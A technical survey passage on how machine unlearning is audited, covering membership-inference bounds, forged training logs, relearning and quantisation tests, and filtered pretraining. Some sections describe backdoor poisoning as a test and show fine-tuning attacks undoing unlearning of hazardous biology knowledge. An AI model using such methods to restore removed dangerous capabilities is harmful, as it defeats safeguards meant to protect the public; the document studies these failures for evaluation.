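The values of ε in the previous sections are upper limits established by proofs, and the true ε of a procedure may be far lower. An outside test can only establish a lower limit. A successful attack shows that ε is at least a certain size, which refutes the certificate if that size exceeds the certified value. A failed attack doesn't confirm the certificate, because the attack may have been poor.

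### From an attack to a bound on ε

The usual test is membership inference, set up as a hypothesis test. The attacker must decide whether the developer trained a given model on the forget set and then unlearned that set, or retrained the model without it. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attacker labels "unlearned". The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of retrained models that the attacker labels "unlearned".

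The models labelled "unlearned" form a set, and (ε, δ)-unlearning limits the probability of every set of models. The first inequality therefore gives $\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$, or

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If the attack has a true positive rate of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. This refutes a developer's claim that ε = 0.5, which would allow a true positive rate of at most 0.082, even though the attack misses 70% of the unlearned models. Applying the same argument to the models labelled "retrained" gives a second bound of ln(0.95/0.70), or about 0.3. The auditor reports the larger bound.

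### How many models the evidence takes

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of models. Suppose an attack correctly labels 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. Its false positive rate could still be 2.95%, since an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 attempts. At 95% confidence for each rate, the auditor can say only that the false positive rate is below 2.95% and the true positive rate is above 97.05%. This shows only that ε is at least about 3.5, even if the unlearning procedure did nothing.

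The largest ε a test can establish grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Establishing an ε of 8 takes about 9,000 models of each kind. On small convex problems, where training takes almost no time, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 200,000 test points, and this kind of bound levelled off near 10.2. They note that with ten runs, even an attack that makes no errors gives a bound of zero.

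The main audit gets more evidence from each run by testing many guesses about one model. The auditor divides the candidate forget data into batches and picks half of them at random. The developer's code trains a model on those batches and the retain set, then unlearns the batches. The auditor then uses the resulting model to guess which batches were in the training data. If the unlearning worked perfectly, about half of the guesses would be right.

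If the procedure satisfies the definition with δ = 0, each unlearned model is within ε of the retrained one, so any two are within 2ε of each other. With six batches there are 20 ways to choose three, and the chance of guessing the whole selection correctly is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+19}.$$

A similar formula covers partly correct guesses. The auditor may know the algorithms, the starting weights and the order of the training data, but not the random noise. The attack uses only the unlearned model's outputs, and previous runs show how those outputs usually differ when a batch was in the training data.

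### Measured against claimed ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied this audit to a small image network trained on CIFAR-100 and to a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The forget set was about 10% of the training data. For the images, it was either a random sample or a set drawn mostly from classes that the retain set lacked. The table gives the lower bounds on ε, at 95% confidence, for three methods that have no valid certificate in these settings.

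| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

The audit measured an ε of about zero on CIFAR-100 for Koloskova and colleagues' method, which clips the whole model and adds noise, even where the claimed ε was 100,000. It also did not refute the rewinding method's certificates. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe the results as a sharp separation between certified and uncertified methods.

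These numbers cannot be compared directly, however, because the audit tested the two groups of methods differently. For the certified methods, it used six batches of 750 photographs. By the formula above, 100 runs of perfect guessing would have given a bound of only about 3.2, so this test could not have produced a value like 142.5. For the uncertified methods, it used 4,500 single photographs, and the highest possible bound was above 1,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose large batches for the certified methods because single photographs leak too little under those methods for the guesses to beat chance. The near-zero result is still informative, since the attack fell well short of 3.2, but it cannot distinguish an ε of 5 from one of 100,000.

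The value of 142.5 is so high because it covers the deletion of 2,250 photographs at once. By the audit's formula, it corresponds to about 71% correct answers among the 3,000 photographs on which the auditor guessed. For a single photograph, that is odds of about 2.5 to 1, or an ε of roughly 0.9.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues take the figure of 142.5 as evidence that the Newton-style certificate fails without convexity. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does allow non-convex losses, but it requires enormous noise, so too little noise may be the better explanation. Strictly, the audit refutes only guarantees with δ = 0, and certificates based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. With 4,500 candidates, even a δ of $10^{-10}$ makes the audit's formula useless.

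A low result proves little. Gradient ascent had a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare, which would be excellent in a certificate, but no theorem supports it, and the same method reached 79.5 on photographs.

### Attacks that miss what is there

Many papers on unlearning report that membership inference does little better than chance against their method. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that these results are often due to weak attacks. The common *population attack* applies one decision rule to all examples. A *per-example attack* learns a separate rule for each example, using models that unlearned it and models that never trained on it.

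Suppose a retrained model gives the correct class of an easy photograph a probability of 0.95, while an unlearned model gives it 0.99. For a hard photograph, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.60. A population attack that uses a threshold of 0.80 for both photographs classifies both models as unlearned on the easy one and as retrained on the hard one, so it is right half the time. Separate thresholds of 0.97 for the easy photograph and 0.40 for the hard one classify both models correctly every time.

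Hayes and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on Google's language model PaLM 2 and on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Per-example attacks were much stronger, and they reduced or eliminated the protection that many unlearning methods had seemed to offer. Several methods made some forgotten examples harder to detect and others easier. Under two leading methods, more than half of the retained training examples also leaked more information after unlearning, so one person's deletion request can reduce the privacy of people who made no request.

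Hayes and colleagues attribute this partly to examples being unlearned at different speeds. A run that stops when the average forget loss looks right has unlearned some examples too much and others too little. A simple attempt to choose a stopping point for each example did not fix the problem.

### Better yardsticks

An attack's raw accuracy is hard to interpret because the attack can be biased. If it tends to classify blurred photographs as "forgotten" and the forget set contains more of them, even a retrained model will seem to leak. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this bias by treating the evaluation as a cryptographic game.

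The game divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the resulting model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set they came from. The attacker's *advantage* is the difference between how often it answers "forget set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible divisions of the data. Every example is in the forget set as often as in the test set, so biases cancel and a model retrained on the retain set alone gives every attacker an advantage of exactly zero.

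Trying every division is impossible, so Tu and colleagues use two, with the forget and test sets swapped. The swap keeps an attacker's advantage against a retrained model at zero. If the two divisions were random instead, an attacker that recognises particular examples could reach an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

The quality score is 1 minus the best attacker's advantage. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data to forget, a network that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attacks, which judged one example at a time. When they trained the network with differential privacy at ε = 600, it scored above 0.9, again without unlearning. They count this as support for a theorem that guarantees a score of at least $4(1-\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)-1$. This bound is negative once ε exceeds about 1.1, so at ε = 600 the theorem guarantees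 nothing and cannot explain the high score.

A network that guesses at random would get a perfect score in this game, because it treats forgotten and test examples alike. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this failure "catastrophic unlearning" and propose a measure that detects it, KLoM (KL divergence of margins). The *margin* is a score for how strongly a classifier prefers the correct class. For a given input, the evaluator collects the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned networks and computes

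$$\mathrm{KLoM}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{retrained margins}\,\Vert\,\text{unlearned margins}\big).$$

A score of zero means the two sets of margins match perfectly, and the estimation method caps scores near 12. If both sets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at 2 and the other at 4, the score is 2. Georgiev and colleagues compute the score for forgotten, retained and unseen inputs and report the 95th percentile in each group, which exposes damage that an average would hide. A random classifier fails the test because its margins differ from those of retrained networks.

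KLoM resembles the formal definition but is weaker. It compares outputs on one input at a time and averages over models, so it can miss a rare but serious leak. Suppose that unlearning matches retraining in 99% of runs but reproduces a deleted record in the other 1%, and that retraining never reproduces it. KLoM is then only about 0.01, but no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is at least 0.01.

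### What one deployed model can show

All these tests evaluate a procedure by running it many times. A company deploys one model, and for the largest models there are no retrained copies to compare it with. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. A hundred retrained copies at that price would cost over $10 billion.

Small versions of a model can help compare unlearning methods. Tu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed the same across data set sizes and network designs. But a ranking is of little use for estimating how much of a particular record remains in a particular large model.

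A single model can still provide strong evidence of failure if the retrained model's behaviour is predictable without training it. Suppose a deleted file contained a random 20-digit number that appears nowhere else. A retrained model would complete the number with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. Under a certificate with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model could do so with a probability of at most about 0.00001. If the deployed model completes the number, either something very unlikely has happened or the certificate is false. If the model fails to complete it, another attack might still extract the number.

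A developer can also prepare for such a test before training by writing 1,000 random strings, flipping a coin to decide whether to add each one to the training data, and later unlearning those it added. An auditor then scores all the strings on the single finished model and guesses which were added. The omitted strings serve as the comparison, so nobody has to retrain. An auditor guessing at random would get 500 right on average, and 600 correct answers would be more than six standard deviations above that. Sarmasarkar and colleagues took this idea from audits of differential privacy. They found that each planted example gives weaker evidence about a guarantee for whole forget sets, so they still combined several runs.

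Testers can also use poisoned data to check unlearning. In a *backdoor* attack, someone adds training images with a small mark and a false label, so that the model learns to give that label to anything with the mark. A model would not learn this response from clean data, so if it persists after unlearning, the poisoned images probably still have some influence. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 backdoored images in one test and 2,500 or 5,000 falsely labelled ones in another. The results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, maintained accuracy on test images with 2,500 false labels but not with 5,000.

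The test assumes that the developer has found all the poisoned images. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that when some remain unidentified in the retain set, even retraining brings the backdoor back. In that case, a persistent backdoor does not show that the unlearning failed. If the backdoor disappears, the poisoned images may still influence the model in other ways, since a method may suppress only the most visible effect.

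Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, use a criterion that needs only the released model and the original data, with no retrained model for comparison. Roughly, an observer should be unable to tell whether the model is processing retained data alone or a mixture of retained and forgotten data. They prove links between this criterion and retraining under conditions on accuracy and smoothness. But if the observer sees only predictions and the forget set is a random sample, a model that fits all its training data equally well can pass before any unlearning. A retrained model might do worse on this criterion because it has not seen the forgotten examples, so its predictions may differ between them and the retained data. The criterion concerns what the forgotten data add beyond the retained data, not whether the model ever trained on them.

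### The same parameters from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even someone with full access to the weights could not determine whether a model has unlearned particular data, because training on different data can produce the same parameters.

A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. In the one-number model with records 2, 4, 6 and 8, a batch of 2 and 8 has the same average gradient as a batch of 4 and 6, whatever the model's current value. A developer who trained on 2 and 8 can therefore write 4 and 6 in the training log. The recorded models stay the same, each step still passes a check, and the 8 no longer appears in the log. Thudi and colleagues, whose argument this is, call it *forging*.

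An exact match is not always possible. A batch of 6 and 8 averages 7, which no batch from the other three records can reach. But a verifier has to tolerate small errors anyway, because different hardware gives slightly different results. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the parameter update from a single record, $b$ the batch size and τ a tolerance. The average update of a random batch lies within τ of its expected value with a probability of at least

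$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}.$$

If two batches each produce an update within τ of the expected update, their updates are at most 2τ apart, so one batch can stand in for the other. The probability that a batch meets this condition approaches 1 as batches grow, and Thudi and colleagues prove that forging an entire log of fixed length becomes almost certain for any tolerance. Practical batches may be far too small for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. With $\sigma^2=1$, τ = 0.1 and batches of 1,000, the probability is 0.9 per step, so the guaranteed probability of forging a 1,000-step log is only about $10^{-46}$. Raising that to one half takes batches of about 144,000.

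Forging worked better in practice. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tried to replace batches that contained one particular image. When they drew batches of 1,000 images at random from the other images, the best replacement reproduced the recorded parameters to within about 0.000001. With only 1,000 images to choose from, the error stayed below 0.0001.

These were single steps, and a forged log keeps the original checkpoints, so its errors never accumulate. Actually training on the substitute batches could produce a model that drifts away from the recorded one. The experiment was also an easy case because, at its step size of 0.01, one image in a batch of 1,000 moves the parameters by only 0.00001 times the length of its gradient, so almost any other image could take its place. Forging is much harder for a unique document that the model has memorised,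 which is the kind of record whose deletion matters most.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the parameters. They say this invalidates existing approximate methods, since a developer could leave the model unchanged and claim success. Their criticism applies to definitions that accept any model retraining could produce. Under the (ε, δ) definition, it also matters how often retraining produces that model. In the one-number example, a run on the records 2, 4 and 6 stays at 5 if every batch consists of 4 and 6. With random batches, the chance of that over 100 steps is $3^{-100}$, so leaving the model at 5 does not satisfy the definition.

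They reply that the developer could change how often each batch is drawn until the two distributions match. But choosing frequencies that imitate the deleted record, the 8, requires knowing that record, so the procedure still depends on it. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, provided someone verifies that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

### What logs and attestation can add

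A log that the developer writes alone is weak evidence, because the developer has every checkpoint and can look for substitute batches. Forbidding later changes to the log does not help, since the developer can produce a second log and present it as a new run.

Forging is easy because the developer is free to choose the batches, but a verifier can remove that freedom. Before retraining, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the retain set. A public source of randomness then fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof attests that the stated program ran on that data and produced weights with a particular fingerprint, which users can compare with the deployed model's. Thudi and colleagues recommend this kind of verifiable computation, though they expect it to cost too much for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator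 could do the checking.

Attestation cannot show that the retain set is free of the deleted record's influence, because the set may include a copy under another name, a paraphrase, or text generated by the old model. Thudi and colleagues therefore also want controls on where the data came from.

For a certified method, the verifier also has to check how the noise was drawn. A developer who draws the noise 100 times and releases the most accurate result has run a different procedure from the one in the theorem, and the stated ε may not hold for it. The random seed also has to come from someone other than the developer, and the developer has to release the first result.

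## Removing data and removing knowledge

If a developer overcame the difficulties described so far and held a valid certificate with a small ε for a large language model, the model would behave much as if it had never been trained on the forget set. It might still contain the information in that set, because a model retrained without the set can learn the same information from the rest of the training data.

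### One address on three pages

Three web pages give a woman's home address: her old blog, a club's membership list and a local news story. At her request, the developer unlearns the blog page, but the other two pages stay in the retain set. Suppose 70% of retraining runs would produce a model that gives the address when asked. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the probability that unlearning produces a model that withholds it is at most 1.65 × 0.3, or about 49%. So at least half of the unlearned models must still reveal the address, and a method that always suppressed it would violate the certificate.

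Even if the developer removes all three pages, a retrained model may be able to infer the address. One retained page may include the fact that she lives above the bakery, and another may give the bakery's location. The model can also get the address from its context if a user pastes in the old blog page or a search tool fetches it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of data on the parameters from suppressing certain outputs, two goals that people often confuse. It lists five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

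| Mismatch | In the address example |
|---|---|
| Suppressing outputs does not remove training data | A filter blocks the address in answers, but the blog page still affects the parameters |
| Removing training data does not guarantee suppression | The model gives the address from the club's list |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A prompt with details about the woman leads the model to an answer it could not have given without them |
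| Outputs are not the same as their uses | A stalker asks for the bus timetable of her village |
| Unlearning has unintended consequences | The model also gets worse at questions about the club |

A developer who deletes data to suppress an output has to decide how much to delete. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far too much. In their example about model outputs, a developer retrains a model without a patient's records. If a user supplies her age and address, the model can still reveal her health status by combining them with patterns from similar patients.

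Language models can complete a passage word for word even after researchers have filtered it out of the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples. One is the list of the first American presidents with their terms of office, which many other texts contain in part. For a replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) collected passages that OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, had memorised. Many were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text usually exists in many slightly different copies, so deleting exact matches leaves the variants in place.

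### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants a model to forget only C. If the model still knows A and B and can reason, it can infer C again. The developer could also remove A or B, but the model was supposed to keep both. Disabling the model's ability to reason would ruin it. Blocking only the inference from A and B to C is possible in principle, but training tends to produce simple general rules, and such a narrow exception may fail when someone rephrases the question. None of these options matches retraining, because a retrained model would keep A, B and its ability to reason.

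How much else the developer has to remove depends on how many combinations of retained facts imply the fact, and on whether those combinations overlap. If three pairs of retained facts each imply the woman's address and have no facts in common, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each pair. If all three pairs include the name of her street, removing that one fact is enough.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, apply this argument to dangerous knowledge. They argue that a model may rebuild a capability in chemistry or cybersecurity by recombining harmless knowledge it kept, much of which is useful to doctors, chemists and security engineers.

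The argument is much weaker for a fact with few links to others. Nobody can derive a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, and removing it along with the few pages that mention it has almost no effect on the rest of what the model can do. A cluster of facts can be removed in the same way if little outside it implies anything inside it. Barez and colleagues regard privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning because the targets are specific, identifiable records. But a stronger model can draw longer inferences from the same data, so it may be able to derive a fact that a weaker model could not.

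### Relearning as a test

The post-processing property means that a model indistinguishable from a retrained one remains indistinguishable after any further training, so further training can be used to test removal. Suppose that after 100 steps of it, 5% of retrained models and 90% of unlearned ones can output a forgotten fact. Then ε must be at least ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

If an unlearned model recovers a fact faster than a retrained model does, that is therefore evidence against removal. Recovery at the same speed is not evidence against removal, because both models may have learned the fact from the retained data or the new training data. It does not prove removal either, since another test might still distinguish the models.

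Both kinds of model must go through the same further training, which may even include the forgotten texts. This would put the woman's address back in both models, but the comparison would remain valid. It requires more than one model of each kind, because *The Unseen Threat* shows that inputs tailored to one particular model can make the two kinds easier to tell apart than the certificate for the whole distribution suggests.

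A model that relearns more *slowly* than a retrained one also differs from it. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how long relearning takes by adding up the excess loss on the forget set along the way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[F_f(w_t)-F_f^*\big],$$

where $w_0$ is the unlearned model, $w_t$ is the model after $t$ steps of training on the forget set, and $F_f^*$ is the lowest possible forget loss. For a strongly convex loss and gradient descent, they prove that this delay is at most the condition number times the initial excess loss. They then design an unlearning method for image models that tries to make the delay as long as possible.

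The one-number model shows the problem with that aim. The forget set is the record 8, and with their step size gradient descent reaches 8 in one step, so the delay equals the initial excess loss. It is 9 for the original model at 5, 16 for the retrained model at 4, and 64 for a model at 0. The model at 0 has the longest delay, even though it is the furthest from the retrained model. Tran and Woo's method also trains on the retain set, which limits the damage, but a long delay on its own does not show that unlearning matched retraining.

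### Further training of unlearned language models

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets up the comparison the test requires. Ideally, harmless further training should not bring a forgotten text back in a retrained model, but it tended to do so in unlearned models.

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports the same effect, found by accident. After the model unlearned news articles from MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models have forgotten particular news stories and books, it was worse at answering questions in general. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, meant to repair this, restored its general accuracy but also its knowledge of the forgotten articles. The instruction data were unlikely to contain the news stories, so the paper concludes that the knowledge had remained in the weights. This is good evidence, but a model retrained without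 the articles might also answer some questions about them better after the same fine-tuning, and only recovery beyond that level counts against removal.

Recovery after training on *related* documents is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the facts again from those documents. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found that none withstood a short fine-tuning attack. The paper's own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to training on general encyclopedia text, but training on related documents still undid it. A company can respond by applying the same unlearning update again after each fine-tuning, which takes little computation, but only if it has kept control of the weights and not published them.

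Making an unlearned model more resistant to attacks can also make it less accurate. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) varied the strength of a regularisation term on FaithUn, another unlearning benchmark. A weak term left the unlearned model highly vulnerable to attacks. A stronger term reduced this vulnerability, but beyond a certain strength the model lost accuracy on questions it should still have been able to answer.

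An experiment with artificial grammars suggests why recovery can be so quick. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned networks on a grammar with some rules deleted. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules but lost their internal representations of them only much later. In between, they relearned most levels of the deleted rules much faster than a network starting from random parameters. After long fine-tuning, this advantage remained only at the top level, and the networks relearned the lower levels more slowly than from a random start. A random start is a weaker baseline than a retrained model, which would already have learned the remaining rules.

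### Filtered pretraining as a reference

For dangerous knowledge, the closest equivalent of a retrained model is one whose developers filtered the subject out before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This excluded about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. A weaker version used a trained classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage of training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

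O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew using biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model without the knowledge can score well above chance on the biology questions, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing the choices.

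The researchers compared the filtered models with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two approaches were about equally effective at first. The researchers then trained all the models further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the additional text was the same for all the models and could not have taught them the answers, the difference must come from what the models still contained. This is the clearest evidence so far that suppression after training leaves a model in a different state from one that never learned the material. The filtered models are only an approximate reference, because the filter removed more than the circuit breakers' target texts and the developers repeated some retained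 text to reach the same number of tokens.

The filtered models also resisted training on the hazardous subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the methods applied after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they performed well on 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking defended better against this because it impairs a model's use of such passages, so it complements filtering. No combination of methods worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

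Filtering does not work for everything. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from acquiring precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. This fits the argument about connected facts, since documents throughout the data support a tendency.

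Errors in the filter also make a filtered model a less reliable reference. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling enormous data sets as the main obstacle to filtering. It proposes concentrating the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters during training and then removing those parameters, which tolerates more labelling errors than filtering does.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with unlearning by how many training tokens a model needed to regain the baseline's performance. The unlearning method was RMU, which pushes the model's internal representation of target text towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as models unlearned with RMU, and models trained on data with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The gap grew with model size,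 so results from small models probably make unlearning look better than it would on large ones.

One of the newest methods is slower to undo than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on text without medical documents and, at regular intervals, took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents. At about a billion parameters, the filtered model had to train on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised this to 0.15 million, and ascent during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. The resistance grew with model size, with little loss of general performance.

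This may improve safety, but it isn't data removal. The medical documents influenced the final model, and the twentyfold delay distinguishes it from a model trained without them. It therefore could not be certified as unlearned, though a developer who wants resistance to misuse may prefer it.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens to bring its average loss on medical papers down far enough to stop the count, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. These figures are hard to reconcile because the two studies measured different things in models of different sizes. A model can lower its average loss by picking up vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. Recovery rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

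### Compression

Developers often compress a model before using it by *quantisation*, which rounds each parameter to a coarse grid so that it takes up 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so a model retrained without that set cannot gain knowledge of it this way. If rounding restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, that knowledge was still in the unlearned model.

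*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains how this can happen. If the grid has steps of 0.1 and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5. If most changes are that small, the compressed unlearned model is almost the same as the compressed original. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities.

*QUAIL* (2026) reports that low-bit quantisation restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, also say that compression harms forgetting more than it harms general performance. They propose updating only the layers that matter most for forgetting, and report better results on MUSE and on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors.

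Other results show that this failure is avoidable. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered a 6-billion-parameter Yi model's accuracy on the forget set from 79% to zero, and 4-bit quantisation restored none of it. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, including on WMDP, although 4-bit models were somewhat worse in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) claims the same robustness on MUSE, but 4-bit quantisation raised its score for remembered knowledge on news by 9.4 points, to 28.8, while lowering the score on books by 5.4 points.

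If an unlearning method's changes survive quantisation, that shows only that they were larger than the spacing of the quantisation grid. Suppose retraining would have moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.61. A method that moves it to 0.90 also survives the rounding, but leaves the parameter about three times as far from the retrained value as it was originally. If the knowledge returns after compression, that is therefore strong evidence that it was not removed, while its failure to return is only weak evidence that it was.

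### Guarantees for a whole domain

People who want to remove a subject do not usually have a finished list of records. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, define the goal for the domain instead. They treat the unwanted domain as a probability distribution $p_1$ and the domain to keep as $p_2$. The developer deletes some examples, which leaves data with distribution $p$, and must satisfy

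$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert p)\ge\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\Vert p)\le\gamma.$$

The edited data must be at least α away from the unwanted domain and at most γ from the retained one. (The paper writes ε instead of γ, but this ε is unrelated to the ε of a certificate.) The method only decides which examples to delete, and the developer then trains on the edited data.

For two bell curves of the same shape, there is an exact limit. Any α above $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert p_2)$ requires

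$$\gamma\ge\big(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert p_2)}\big)^2.$$

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the retained data centred at 0 and the unwanted data at 2. The divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres, which is 2. Deleting every unwanted example gives α = 2 and γ = 0. Raising α to 4.5 would require moving the centre of the edited data to −1, which distorts the retained domain by γ = 0.5. If the two centres were only 0.2 apart, complete deletion would give an α of 0.02. Deletion alone cannot separate two domains that overlap this much, and the same is true of connected facts.

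The definition also limits the loss of a model trained on the edited data. On the unwanted domain, the log loss of an ideal predictor exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

$$\alpha-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_1(x)\Vert p(x)\big),$$

where the second term compares only the inputs. Under pure covariate shift, the whole divergence comes from the inputs, so this bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. If questions about a dangerous subject have answers that follow from ordinary chemistry, the theorem does not promise that a model trained on ordinary chemistry will get them wrong.

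Allouah and colleagues prove how many examples must go only for one-dimensional bell curves with a known spread. One strategy deletes unwanted examples at random. The other deletes those furthest from the average of the retained data, because they distort the fit most. With $n_1$ unwanted examples, and leaving out constants, achieving a given γ takes about

$$n_1\big(1-\sqrt{\gamma}\big)\ \text{(random)},\qquad n_1\big(1-\gamma^{1/4}\big)\ \text{(selective)}.$$

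For γ = 0.01, that is 90% and 68% of the unwanted examples. The selective formula assumes the two domains are fairly similar and there are plenty of retained examples.

In the experiments, selective deletion reduced the number of deletions needed by less on text than on images. The researchers measured what share of the unwanted domain's records had to be deleted to halve a classifier's success on that domain. For toxic comments, the share was 100% with random deletion and 85% with selective deletion. For photographs of cats, it was 80% and 50%. Neither selective result would satisfy a legal right to have every record erased, because some records stay in the data.

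The definition can even hold when the developer deletes nothing. With 1,000 unwanted examples centred at 2 and 10,000 retained ones centred at 0, the average of all the data is about 0.18. The fitted curve then has a divergence of 1.65 from the unwanted domain, compared with 2 after complete deletion, so a developer who had chosen α = 1.5 would not need to delete anything. A small group has little effect on a single average, but a large language model can memorise one page among billions.

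*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the KL limits with a hypothesis test. An observer sees a sample and must decide whether it comes from the edited data or from one of the two domains. For every permitted rate of false alarms, the definition limits the rate of misses. The edited data must be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted domain as two chosen reference distributions are to tell from each other, and at least as hard to tell from the retained domain as a second such pair. This definition implies the KL version and gives exact limits for more kinds of distribution, including normal distributions in any number of dimensions and Poisson distributions.

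If the reference pairs are bell curves with centres 2 and 0.2 standard deviations apart, the total variation distance from the edited data is at least 0.68 for the unwanted domain and at most 0.08 for the retained one. A large distance means that *some* measurement separates the edited data from the unwanted domain. That measurement might be the frequency of a few technical words, so the guarantee does not show that a model trained on the edited data lacks any particular fact.

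Pandey and Kulkarni also find that neither random nor selective deletion achieves everything their limits allow. Both papers assume that the samples are independent and already sorted into unwanted and retained, so a developer has to do that sorting before either theorem applies.

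## When a theorem carries over to a deployed model

A theorem applies to a deployed model only if the model satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The procedure can *enforce* some of them. For example, shortening any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 guarantees a gradient limit of 1 for any network and any data. A developer can *measure* others on the finished model, such as the length of the forget gradient. A developer can only *suppose* the rest, such as global convexity or a unique minimum, because checking them would mean examining every possible setting of the parameters.

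Assumptions that the program enforces hold for a network of any size, and anyone who can inspect the program can check them. A measurement establishes an assumption only if it covers everything the proof relies on. A developer can compute the forget gradient at the trained model exactly, because it depends on only one setting of the parameters. But the distance bound for convex losses needs a lower limit on curvature all the way from the trained model to the retrained one, so measuring curvature at the trained model is not enough. If an assumption is taken for granted and is false, the theorem does not apply to the deployed model.

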